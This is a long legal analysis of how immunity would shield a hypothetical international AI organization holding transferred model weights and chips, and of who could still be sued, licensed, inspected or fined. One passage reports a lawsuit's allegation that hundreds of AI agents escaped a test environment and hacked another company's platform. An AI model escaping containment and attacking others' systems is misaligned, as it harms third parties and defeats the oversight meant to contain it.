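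If the United States took an American developer's assets, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act would not apply. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use, and the developer could sue for that compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. A foreign-owned developer usually could too, if its home country allowed Americans to bring similar claims there. Such a suit would get the developer money but would not return the weights.

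It is less clear whether *Philipp* applies if the organization takes the property itself. The organization has no nationals, so an American developer could argue that the case is irrelevant. The organization might answer that the United States, as a member, took part in the decision. A judge would then have to decide whether to attribute the taking to its members, which courts usually avoid when they treat an organization as a separate legal person.

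In *Republic of Hungary v. Simon* (2025), survivors alleged that Hungary had sold Jewish property it seized during the Holocaust, mixed the proceeds with its other money, and later used some of that money for business in the United States. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that mixing the funds was not enough to establish the required link between the property and the United States.

Chips have serial numbers, so their owner could probably trace them. If a government sold them and contributed the proceeds to the example body's general budget, *Simon* would be a serious obstacle. Weights are harder to trace once somebody trains them further. A digital fingerprint can prove that two files are identical, but it changes completely if one number in the file changes, so the developer would need other evidence that the model in Virginia came from the one it lost. Some courts have also doubted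 that the exception covers intangible property, which could exclude a claim to the weights as information, though probably not a claim to the chips.

**Property outside the United States.** The Chabad-Lubavitch movement, a branch of Hasidic Judaism, sued Russia in Washington in 2004 for the return of a library and archive that Soviet authorities had taken. The D.C. Circuit allowed the case in 2008, and the trial court ruled against Russia in 2010. When Russia did not return the collection, the court imposed fines of $50,000 a day. Freshfields reports that the fines have grown to more than $175 million.

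In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit effectively reversed its earlier position, holding that a foreign state itself can be sued under the exception only if the property is in the United States. Property held abroad by a state agency might allow a suit against the agency, but not against the state. The collection was in Russia, so the judgments against Russia were void. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in January 2026.

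The refusal came without comment and does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees. Three other federal appeals courts have allowed suits against the state itself when its agency holds the property. But the appeals court for Virginia, like the one in Washington, follows the narrower view. If a judge in Virginia treated the example body like a foreign state, a developer could sue over weights on the Virginia chips but not over a model held only in Geneva. The body could avoid this exception by keeping the disputed weights outside the United States, but that would make it harder to sell access from its American chips.

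### Checks before a transfer

The founders can avoid many of these disputes if they make their checks while the developer still has the assets and no claimant has to overcome immunity. The order matters, because the results of one check affect the next:

1. **Find every claim.** The founders should search public lien filings, court dockets and copyright records, and read the developer's loan and chip leases. They should also ask about preservation orders and about data licenses that forbid a transfer. A lien search will not reveal a lawsuit, and a search of court records may not reveal a remote shutdown clause.

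2. **Settle the claims or set money aside.** The developer can repay the lender and obtain a written release of the 10,000 chips. If the author's case is too uncertain to settle, a bond from an ordinary insurer could cover a possible judgment. The money should not be in the international body's own account, where immunity might protect it. An independent valuation should confirm that the developer will still be able to pay its other debts, particularly if it is donating the assets.

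3. **Preserve the evidence.** Before delivery, the developer should make a complete copy of the training records and of each model version involved in a lawsuit, and keep them under its own control. If the author does not trust the developer, the court can approve an independent custodian. Digital fingerprints of the files would help to show later that nobody had altered them.

4. **Record who owns what.** The transfer contract should list the chips by serial number and the models by version. It should state whether the body bought, rented, borrowed or received each asset as a gift, and who consented. If the members want a state to keep title, the contract has to say so before delivery. A lender should not have to work out from an old invoice whether its chips belong to the developer, a member state or an organization with immunity.

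## Whether national regulators can license, inspect or fine

A regulator can often refuse a license, send inspectors or impose a fine without going to court. The example body's sixth claim comes from a regulator that has ordered an inspection of the model. Whether the organization must obey the law, whether an inspector may enter and whether anyone can enforce a penalty are separate questions. For example, city hygiene rules may apply to an organization's canteen even though the health inspector cannot enter without an invitation and the city cannot collect a fine.

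### Local law inside the UN's headquarters

Under the 1947 Headquarters Agreement, American federal, state and local law applies in the UN's headquarters district in New York unless the agreement provides otherwise. Section 8 lets the UN make regulations for the district that are necessary for its functions, and American law does not apply there to the extent that it conflicts with those regulations. The United States can take a disputed regulation to arbitration, but the regulation prevails in the meantime.

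The UN has rarely used this power. One of its few regulations, from 1986, limits damages for injuries in the district. Under an exception in Section 8, American authorities may still apply reasonable fire-protection rules. But officials need the Secretary-General's consent to enter the district on duty, so the fire code can bind the UN even if an inspector is refused entry.

An AI organization with the same power over a data center could replace a member's rules on testing models with its own. Its rules would apply only at the site and would not affect laws about selling the model to customers elsewhere.

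The Immunities Act does not let the example body make its own rules in Virginia. The State Department can extend parts of the federal law on foreign missions to international organizations, but according to the U.S. Code, that law's main provisions do not override state or local authority over zoning, land use, health or safety, except where the Secretary of State denies a mission a benefit. County building and fire rules would therefore presumably apply to the data center, even if the county could not enforce them.

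### How France licensed ITER

The founders of ITER, the fusion project in southern France, took the opposite approach to the UN's. Article 14 of ITER's founding agreement requires the organization to observe the host state's laws on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, the environment, workplace safety and a few related subjects. Grammatico-Vidal, then the head legal adviser of the French agency that supports the project, explains in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* that the members accepted this because of the stakes of running a nuclear installation. ITER was the first international organization to operate an installation of this class in France.

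ITER therefore had to apply for a license like any other nuclear operator. France authorized the installation by decree on 9 November 2012. A year later the regulator, then called ASN, set technical requirements for design and construction. These included "hold points", stages at which ITER must stop until the regulator has approved its evidence that the next step is safe.

*Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008) contains ITER's host-state agreement with France, which sets the rules on entry. ITER's buildings are inviolable, but its director-general is treated as having consented to any inspection within an agreed program. The agreement initially set five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, some of which may be unannounced. If inspectors find a problem, they can return repeatedly until ITER has fully carried out the corrective measures.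 They may also take samples and run their own tests.

Inspectors can lack access even when the law clearly applies. French workplace safety law bound ITER from the start, but labor inspectors needed a separate protocol on how they could enter. According to the ITER Organization, the French parliament approved that protocol only in April 2010, two years after the host-state agreement entered into force.

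The regulator, which became ASNR in a 2025 merger, inspected ITER five times that year, the same number as in 2024. It reported that ITER still had to improve its records of safety-related work and was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many design changes. Five inspections a year is not many for a site of that size, but they seem to have been substantive.

### The 2022 hold on reactor assembly

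On 1 February 2021 ITER asked the regulator, ASN, for permission to begin assembling the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine that will contain the fusion reaction, inside its outer casing. ASN had a year to decide, and its president refused the request a week before the deadline, in *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022).

Several of the reasons were connected. ITER had not shown that it could keep workers' radiation exposure within limits, and it had not finished designing the shielding. More shielding would add weight, and ITER's model of the building did not yet include the latest weight changes. The concrete slab under the machine had also come away from some of its earthquake bearings. The first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber at the center of the tokamak, had the wrong dimensions, so there was no guarantee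 that the planned welding would work. The regulator urged ITER to avoid any work on those sections that would be hard to reverse, and to review the design thoroughly, preferably with outsiders, before applying again.

A month later, ITER's head of safety wrote in *The next step in ITER licensing* (Perrier, 2022) that the decision had not affected the assembly schedule, because the sections would not be ready to weld for some time. The hold covered the welding, which ITER considered irreversible, and ITER lowered the first section into the pit in May 2022.

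ITER had to remove the section in 2023. By then the project had found corrosion in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields as well as the faults in the vessel, and ASN reported that work on the tokamak had stopped for repairs. These defects and a redesign of the whole program, rather than the regulator, have caused most of the delay since then. But the regulator's hold did prevent ITER from welding the sections together before it had dealt with the problems.

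The hold was still in place when the French regulator reported on 2025. Four years after the refusal, ITER's seven members, including the United States, China and Russia, were still waiting for the agency's permission to assemble their machine. ITER planned to submit a new application in 2026, and ITER Organization's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026) described early preparations for welding.

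ITER has also obtained concessions. In April 2026 the regulator agreed that pressure-equipment rules designed for conventional reactors should not apply to the vacuum vessel, according to ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026). The vessel remains under nuclear safety supervision. ITER applied and argued its case as an ordinary operator would, and does not seem to have used its immunity as a bargaining tool.

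### ITER's remaining immunities

Article 14 leaves ITER immune from suit and from seizure of its property, with exceptions for matters such as vehicle accidents and certain arbitration awards. ITER's founding agreement provides for compensation when ITER is liable for damage, but specifies that this does not waive its immunity. A neighbor harmed by radiation could therefore be unable to sue even if ITER had breached French safety law.

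The French authorities can stop the machine without a lawsuit. If they think ITER has broken the safety rules, they notify it of the corrections they want. If the two sides find no solution by the deadline, the authorities can impose protective measures and, in an emergency, order ITER to suspend operations. They can act at once if the danger is serious and imminent. These powers appear to conflict with another article, which makes ITER immune from provisional administrative constraint. The more specific power should prevail, because under the agreement ITER's immunities do not reduce its duty to obey safety law.

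The host-state agreement has no clause on nuclear safety fines, and none of the exceptions to ITER's immunity from execution covers them. France could probably shut down the reactor but not collect a €10,000 penalty from ITER's bank account. This limit matters little to a nuclear regulator, because the power to stop work is far more important than the money.

The agreement similarly exempts ITER from import and export restrictions unless they are consistent with the safety laws in Article 14 or the founding agreement's rules on peaceful use and non-proliferation. An AI charter could likewise exempt routine shipments while keeping controls on advanced chips.

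Other organizations have accepted weaker arrangements. CERN is not a nuclear operator under French law, but according to Grammatico-Vidal it agreed in 2000 to give safety guarantees equivalent to those that French law requires. A later agreement between CERN, France and Switzerland aims at best practice "taking into account" the law of each host, which leaves more room for judgment than a duty to obey it. In an agreement published by the Assemblée nationale, France promised the European Space Agency all the permits it needs, free and without delay, which leaves regulators with much less power than the one that stopped ITER.

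### How far the ITER model fits AI

Hold points, where work stops until a regulator approves the next step, would suit AI development quite well. A regulator could require approval before a large training run, before the first sale of access to a model, and before anyone published the weights. Publication is the hardest of these steps to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

A bigger problem is that a clause binding an organization to the host's law does little if the host has no relevant law. Article 14 worked because France already had a detailed nuclear safety statute and an agency with the expertise to apply it. Switzerland does not appear to require a license for frontier models, so a copy of Article 14 in the example body's Geneva agreement would add very little on model safety until the Swiss parliament passed a law on it.

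An organization can also move AI work more easily than a fusion reactor. The example body could train a model in Virginia instead of Geneva, or copy the weights to a third country, but Article 14 covers only the laws of the host state. An AI charter would have to attach the duty to the model or apply it at every site.

Members of an AI body may also be less willing to accept regulation by the host state. A nuclear accident at ITER would harm people in France first, so it was reasonable for France to have the last word on safety. An AI model could cause harm anywhere. The other members might object to the host deciding whether their joint model is safe to train, especially if the host has companies that compete with the body. Immunity is meant to prevent this kind of control by one member. The objection is a good one, but it supports choosing a different regulator, perhaps a joint one, more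 than it supports having none.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is established (European Union, *Article 2*). The example body could not avoid the Act by having its headquarters in Geneva. The Act defines a provider to include public authorities and any "other body", which is wide enough to cover an international organization.

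Article 2(4) of the EU AI Act exempts an international organization only when it uses AI systems under international cooperation or agreements for law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state, and provides adequate safeguards. According to Recital 22, the exemption was meant to protect arrangements for exchanging information and evidence with foreign partners. INTERPOL might qualify when it works with European police, but an organization that sells access to a chatbot would not.

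The exemption's wording, which refers to organizations "falling within the scope of this Regulation", also helps show that the Act covers international organizations in general. Legislators would have had no reason to exempt some of them if immunity already kept them all outside the Act.

The example body might have a better argument about the model it received from the US developer. If the developer had already placed that model on the EU market, the body could say that the developer was still the model's provider. This argument would not work for later models that the body trained itself.

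Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. For an evaluation, it can request access through the model's ordinary software interface or other technical means, including source code. The Act does not let it break into a data center to get this access. Any provider that refuses, including an ordinary company, risks a fine.

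The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the example body earned €2 billion a year from selling access, it could face a fine of up to €60 million. If its income came only from member states' contributions, it would argue that it had no turnover, so the limit was €15 million.

The Commission could probably impose the fine. The EU would not be bound by the body's charter unless it joined, and it is disputed whether unwritten international law gives organizations any immunity. Collecting the money would be harder. The Commission can enforce its fines through national courts in the EU, but the example body keeps its main assets in Switzerland, which is not an EU member, and the United States, where courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. The Commission would have to find a European bank account belonging to the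 body or money that European customers owed it.

A court in an EU state that belonged to the body might have to choose between the charter's immunity from execution and EU law. The EU treaties protect some agreements that member states made before they joined, but a new AI charter would be too late to qualify. EU states that accepted broad immunity for a commercial AI developer might therefore break either the charter or EU law. They would do better to resolve the conflict while negotiating the charter, when the Commission could still object.

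Losing the European market would probably matter more to the body than the fine. If most of its customers were in the EU, an order to withdraw the model would cost it far more than €60 million. That pressure would be much weaker if the body gave its models only to governments outside the EU.

### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raises the same questions, but European authorities have been more generous to international organizations under it. In comments to the European Data Protection Board, ICRC (2022) quoted the Commission's statement that the GDPR "does not apply to international organisations" even inside the EU, because of their privileges and immunities. The board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, is more cautious. Under its *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019), the regulation applies without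 affecting the international law on immunities.

*The GDPR and International Organizations* sets out both positions. One side relies on the EU's duty to respect international law to argue that the GDPR does not apply at all, in which case the example body owes European users nothing under it. The other side would first ask whether the regulation's ordinary rules on scope cover the organization, and then consider any immunity it has. If the GDPR applies subject to immunity, the body might owe those users the usual duties in any country that had not granted it immunity, or after a waiver.

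The second view seems better for an AI body. It separates whether a duty exists from whether it can be enforced, and it fits the AI Act, whose drafters assumed that an organization could be both immune and within the law's scope. The Commission's statement was also informal, and the Commission was probably thinking of humanitarian agencies more than software sellers.

The body's immunity does not protect companies and public authorities that send it personal data. JD Supra's *How does GDPR apply to the transfer of personal data* quotes the board's reply to the UN's chief lawyer, in which the board confirmed that anyone subject to the GDPR must follow it when exchanging data with international organizations, including the rules on international transfers. The example body's immunity would not entitle a German hospital to upload patient records to the body's model. A developer that moved European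 users' conversations to the body along with its training logs would need a legal basis for the transfer, and the authorities could fine the developer if it had none.

### American AI laws

The main US state law on frontier models in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but California does not license models or send inspectors to examine them. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but does not take effect until January 2027.

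The California law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The example body could argue that it falls outside the law because it only received a finished model. The original developer did train the model but may no longer control how anyone uses it. A transfer could therefore leave a gap in the law even if the body had no immunity. The gap would close if the body started to train its own frontier models.

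If the law did apply, the Immunities Act would not necessarily defeat a claim for a penalty. The attorney general would have to sue, and would argue that the claim is based on selling access to the model in the United States, which is commercial activity. A court might instead find that the claim is really based on the failure to publish a document. When the state tried to collect, it would face the same limits as the electricity supplier. A self-executing treaty granting absolute immunity would block the lawsuit.

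As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a licensing or inspection system for frontier AI. Three major proposals would set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The third is Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act. If Congress wanted any of these to cover international organizations, it should name them in the text and address their immunity from search. A later statute can override both the Immunities Act and a treaty as domestic law, but courts expect Congress to make that intention clear.

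### The regulator's order to inspect the model

The result of the sixth claim depends on which regulator gave the order. A California official would have no power to inspect. A federal official would have that power only if one of the pending bills became law, and even then could not simply enter the Virginia data center. The Immunities Act's bar on searches would probably apply, because the Supreme Court has treated safety inspections of business premises as searches since 1967. The body's records would also be protected as archives.

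The European Commission has the best legal basis for an order today. It could ask for access to a model that an international body sold in the EU, and the body would probably have a duty to provide it. If the body refused, the Commission could buy access and test the model as a customer, but it would not see the weights, the training records or any version kept for internal use.

An ITER-type clause would help the regulator only if it included the details that France negotiated. A general promise to obey national law might not be an express waiver of the immunity from search, since American courts often read waivers narrowly. A clause that treated the body as having consented to a stated number of inspections a year, some of them unannounced, would be much safer. It should also state what the inspectors may do, such as test the model in a secure room and copy the relevant logs. The regulator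 would also need the power to suspend access to the model or stop a training run if the tests showed a danger.

The clause would have to apply in Virginia as well as Geneva, because the chips are in Virginia. If the members wanted European inspections, it would also have to name the European Commission, since the EU would not host either site. Without a waiver of immunity from execution, a regulator with all these powers could switch the model off but might be unable to collect a fine.

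## Who can still be sued or ordered to act in the organization's place

A regulator that cannot collect a fine from the example body could look for a person or organization connected to it that has no immunity, and so could the family, the lender and the other claimants. The candidates include the developer that trained the model, any company that runs it for the body, the staff, the 12 member states and the suppliers. Some of them could pay damages or hand over documents, but few could change how the model runs, because the body controls it.

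### The original developer

A developer remains liable for its past conduct after it gives a model away. In October 2026 the owners of copyrights in 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic for nearly $50 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. They allege, among other things, that Anthropic trained its models on the lyrics. If Anthropic transferred all its models to an international organization, it would still have to defend the case and pay any damages.

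A court order about future conduct is much less useful after a transfer to an international organization. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups rely on the state's law against unfair business practices and seek an injunction, not damages. Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

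Suppose the groups won such an order against a developer that had already given its best model to the example body. The developer could not train a successor, and it probably could not send the body new versions or lend it engineers to build them. But the body would still have its copy and could keep selling access to it. A broad order might even make that copy more dangerous by stopping the developer from repairing a flaw it had found, so a judge would be wise to exempt safety fixes.

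The groups' main example shows the same limit. They describe a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform. The platform's owner could seek damages from OpenAI no matter where the model is now, but an injunction against OpenAI would not prevent a similar escape from an international organization's computers.

Plaintiffs who want some control over a model therefore need to act before it leaves the developer. They could ask the judge to forbid the transfer, or to allow it only if the developer keeps a contractual right to test the model or recall a version. A court could later order the developer to use that right. But if the international organization refused to cooperate, the developer would have to enforce the contract against it despite its immunity.

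### A private company that runs the model

If the example body hired a private company to run its models, the company would probably claim to share the body's immunity. The leading case against that claim concerns spyware.

NSO Group, an Israeli company, licenses the spyware program Pegasus to governments. WhatsApp sued it in 2019, alleging that NSO had sent malicious code through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it had acted as an agent of foreign governments and so shared the immunity of foreign officials. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected this argument in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (Forrest, 2021). It held that a company can have foreign sovereign immunity only if it meets the definition of a foreign state in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, for example because a government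 owns most of its shares. NSO did not meet that definition, and its customers' use of the software for police work made no difference.

The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in 2023. Two years later a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The trial judge cut the award to about $4 million but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

The same reasoning should apply to a company working for an international organization. The Immunities Act protects the organization, its officers and employees, and the representatives of member governments. It does not mention contractors, though Congress could easily have added them.

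A federal judge in Virginia might be less sure, because the Fourth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts there, granted immunity in 2000 to an American security company that had followed Saudi Arabia's instructions. Forrest doubted that this reasoning survived the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling against Argentina, which held courts to the text of the statute, but the Fourth Circuit does not have to agree with her. Even under the 2000 ruling, the operator's immunity would depend on the body's. If the body had restrictive immunity and the claim concerned paid access to a model, the body would not be immune from that claim, so the operator would not be either. The 2000 ruling would matter much more if a treaty gave the body absolute immunity, or if the operator was doing noncommercial research on the body's orders.

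A successful claimant could collect from the operator's own bank accounts, but the international body's chips and model weights would remain protected even while the operator holds them.

An order to retrain or delete the model would be harder to get than damages. Under Rule 19 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may have to dismiss a case if it cannot fairly proceed without someone the court cannot bring in. In 2008 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a dispute over assets linked to Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines. The Philippine government had a serious claim to the money and was immune, so the case could not continue without it. The example body would make the same argument about its own model. Rule 19 is less of an obstacle for a family seeking damages for the operator's negligence, because a person injured by several wrongdoers can usually sue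 just one of them.

### A company that acts for a government inside the body

The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) had the protection NSO lacked. Congress created COMSAT in 1962 as a private company with public shareholders. It represented the United States in INTELSAT, an international organization of 119 nations that ran a satellite network. PanAmSat, which owned the first private international communications satellite outside INTELSAT, sued COMSAT under the antitrust laws, alleging that COMSAT and other members had passed a resolution to boycott competing systems and had delayed the approvals those systems needed.

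Under an agreement between INTELSAT and the United States, "representatives of the Parties" were immune for their official acts. PanAmSat argued that this phrase meant only individual people. In *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation* (Newman, 1991), the Second Circuit conceded that the argument had some force but held that the phrase also covered COMSAT. COMSAT was one of the "Signatories", the bodies that members chose to take part in INTELSAT's operations, and INTELSAT's founding agreement had called for Signatories to have immunity. The US government also instructed COMSAT on how to act in INTELSAT, and Congress could hardly have meant to expose the company to an antitrust suit for following those instructions.

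COMSAT also sold American telephone companies access to the satellites, and it had no immunity in that role. The court let PanAmSat rewrite its complaint to cover only that business. But in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Comsat Corporation* (1997), the Second Circuit affirmed that PanAmSat could neither obtain evidence about the boycott resolution nor use the resolution to support its remaining claims, and PanAmSat lost. Immunity for one role can therefore keep evidence out of a lawsuit over the other. Congress ended most of COMSAT's immunity in 2000.

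COMSAT won because an international agreement protected it and it was acting for a government. A company that runs a data center under a contract is in NSO's position. A developer would be closer to COMSAT's position if the United States appointed it to represent the country in an AI body and the body's charter gave such representatives immunity.

That could matter in competition cases. According to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), a suit reported in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow their development of AI. Antitrust law applies in the ordinary way to such a deal among companies. But if the companies, acting as government representatives in an international body, voted for the same slowdown, they could cite COMSAT's case, and the plaintiffs might not even get the minutes of the meeting.

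### The people who work there

Staff immunity under the U.S. Code covers only official acts. Unlike the organization's own immunity, it is not tied to the immunity of foreign governments, so the commercial exception should not apply to it. The family might therefore be able to sue the example body for selling a dangerous model but not the engineer who approved the sale. Both American and foreign engineers have this protection.

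If the developer's engineers moved to the example body along with the model, they would have no immunity for their earlier work at the developer. A plaintiff could sue them over that work, and the grand jury could question them about how the developer trained the model.

Few engineers could pay a large judgment, so they are mainly useful to a claimant as witnesses. The organization can waive an employee's immunity if it wants to help. If the Secretary of State decides that a foreign employee's presence is undesirable and informs the organization, that employee loses the benefits of the Act after a reasonable time to leave the country. This may remove a troublesome official, but it would be a poor way to obtain a witness, who could leave before the benefits end.

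### The Tin Council's unpaid debts

If an international organization does not pay its debts, claimants may expect its member states to pay, as the creditors of the International Tin Council did. The council was based in London, and its members were 23 states and the European Economic Community. It tried to keep the price of tin stable by buying when the price was low and selling when it was high. On October 24, 1985, it ran out of money and stopped trading.

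The council's gross commitments exceeded £800 million, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1986). It owed banks about £340 million, according to SUNS (1987), and had agreed to buy 63,504 tonnes of tin at an average of £8,900 a tonne, or about £565 million in total. The tin was worth far less once the council stopped supporting the price.

Britain was willing to pay its share and put up £50 million, but it refused to cover the debts alone. Talks collapsed in March 1986 after some tin-producing countries rejected the proposals. In April, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would withdraw the council's immunities. The minister answered that the headquarters agreement bound the United Kingdom to grant them, according to Hansard (1986).

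The creditors then sued the members. They argued that:

- the council was only a name under which the members traded;
- the members had in effect guaranteed its contracts;
- international law made members liable for an organization's debts unless its treaty clearly said otherwise; or
- the council had signed the contracts as the members' agent.

In October 1989 the House of Lords rejected all four arguments. Lawyers usually cite the decision as *J.H. Rayner* (1990), and the judges' speeches appear in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (Keith, Brandon and colleagues, 1989). British law gave the council the legal capacities of a company, so it was separate from its members, and only the parties to a contract are liable under it. Lord Templeman saw no plausible evidence of the supposed international rule, and an English court could not have enforced it anyway. He added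 that anyone who deals with a corporation without asking for guarantees or security does so at their own risk.

Templeman also had a practical objection. If the creditors had won, all of them would have collected from the United Kingdom, which would then have had to negotiate with 22 other states about sharing the cost. The example body's American creditors would have the same incentive to sue the United States.

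The members won on grounds other than state immunity. At an earlier stage, the Court of Appeal held in *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988) that the contracts were commercial, so the states could not have claimed immunity if they had been liable. A supplier that gets a member's written guarantee may therefore be in a strong position, because the guarantee makes the member itself liable, which the tin creditors could not establish.

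Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He wanted the members to agree through diplomacy to fund the debts, and they more or less did. The council approved a settlement of £182.5 million, payable in March 1990, with Britain contributing at most £31.79 million, according to Hansard (1990). The creditors had waited more than four years for this settlement, which was a little over half of what the council had owed the banks alone, although the banks also held tin as security.

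Other countries' courts do not have to follow the ruling. Templeman accepted that members of some legal entities in France, Germany and elsewhere share liability for the entity's debts. But a creditor who relied on this would take a large risk, and few judges would want to make one member pay for 11 others.

### When a member answers for its own conduct

Voting on the governing board does not usually make a member liable, because courts treat the resulting decision as the organization's. In the United States, the person who cast the vote is also immune for official acts. Suing the US government over its own vote would be difficult too, because Congress has allowed many negligence claims against the government but excluded those about discretionary policy decisions.

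A member state is more exposed to liability when its own officials cause the harm. Relatives of the Srebrenica victims could not sue the United Nations, but they had some success against the Netherlands, whose soldiers had served there as UN peacekeepers. Dutch troops had helped to remove about 350 men from the Dutch compound. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court found that the men would have had a 10% chance of survival if they had stayed, so it held the state liable for 10% of their families' losses. By analogy, a member state whose national laboratory ran the example body's model and ignored a safety warning could be liable, even if the laboratory was working for the body.

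Control is another possible ground. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that courts should normally treat a state-owned company as separate from the state, unless the state controls it so extensively that it is only an agent, or the separation would cause fraud or injustice. A claimant could try the same argument against a government that dominated an AI organization. This would be difficult if the organization had 12 members and a working board, but easier if one member chose the director, paid nearly all the costs and gave orders to the engineers.

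European claimants can also complain that a member state set up an organization without a fair way to resolve disputes. In *Gasparini v. Italy and Belgium* (2009), which arose from a dispute over a NATO employee's pension contributions, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states could be responsible for a serious structural flaw in an organization's procedure. The employee lost because the court found no such flaw. A successful complaint would lead to a finding against the state and perhaps compensation, but the court would not order the organization to do anything.

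### Suppliers and the International Criminal Court

The companies that sell an organization its power, chips and cloud services remain subject to national law. An injured person can rarely sue them, because supplying electricity or renting out servers does not normally make a company responsible for what the customer does. But these companies can stop supplying the organization. A power company, for example, can often disconnect a customer that does not pay, without a court first lifting the customer's immunity. A government can also forbid companies to deal with the organization.

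In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft then cancelled Khan's email address and that he moved to a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Khan's bank accounts in Britain were also blocked.

Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft accepts that Khan's account was disconnected but says it was in contact with the court throughout and that the court decided who had access. It later apologized to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence on the subject, according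 to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. In both versions, the prosecutor lost his email because of American sanctions, without anyone having to sue the ICC or enter its building.

The ICC decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. But avoiding American companies may not be enough. In September 2026 ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court amid fears of US sanctions, the Russian technology site CNews reported.

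On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a ban on transactions with it, according to AFP's *US announces sanctions on ICC, hours after Nobel award to former judge* (2026). *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes the measures as a six-month ultimatum. But on the same day the Treasury issued a license letting American technology companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, according to a report in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* relayed by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. If the report is right, the court's software depends on a license that Washington can presumably withdraw.

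An AI organization would be more vulnerable to sanctions than a court. The ICC can change its email provider, but the example body could not easily replace 20,000 rented chips, and the chips it owns would still need spare parts and software updates. The United States would have less reason to sanction an organization it belonged to, but the possibility of sanctions could influence the body's decisions even if they were never imposed.

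Suppliers can also act on their own initiative. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry after reviewing press allegations. Fortune reported that he had earlier promised the company would fight any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, including in court. An organization could ask for a similar promise in its contract, but the supplier could contest an order and still obey it without breaking that promise.

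### The best remaining target for each claim

If the example body's immunity held against all six claimants, their alternatives would differ a great deal:

1. The author should pursue the developer for damages and for the training records it kept.

2. The family should also start with the developer if the harmful behavior came from the original training. American product liability law generally asks whether a defect existed when the product left its maker, though courts are still working out whether an AI model is a product. The developer would blame any changes the body made later. If a private operator had known of the danger and kept the model running, it might be the better target.

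3. The electricity supplier has the poorest choice of defendants, because nobody else owes the $40 million unless a member guaranteed the bill or an operator signed the contract. Its best leverage is to cut off the power, if the contract and Virginia's utility rules allow it.

4. The grand jury should subpoena the developer's own copies of the logs and question engineers about their time there.

5. The lender can demand repayment from the developer, which still owes the loan even though the chips have gone. If the developer is insolvent and a private operator has the chips, the lender could argue that the operator is wrongfully withholding them and owes damages.

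6. The regulator should turn to private companies in its territory that resell the model or build it into their own products. It could restrict what they offer, and in the EU such companies may have duties of their own under the AI Act. That could take the model off much of the local market, but the regulator still would not have inspected it.

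## How states can write limits into the arrangement

Suing the developer or a supplier is often a poor substitute for suing the organization that controls the model. States can preserve claims against the organization by writing limits on its immunity into the charter, the host-state agreement and the transfer contracts. They should do this before they transfer any models or computers, because amending the charter later usually requires most or all members to agree.

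### Keeping title with a state

Negotiators first have to decide who will own the assets, because the U.S. Code protects international organizations, "their property and their assets". If the United States kept title to the 60,000 chips in Virginia and gave the example body only a right to use them, the chips would arguably fall outside that wording. So would model weights if a member state owned the files and the rights in them and licensed them to the body.

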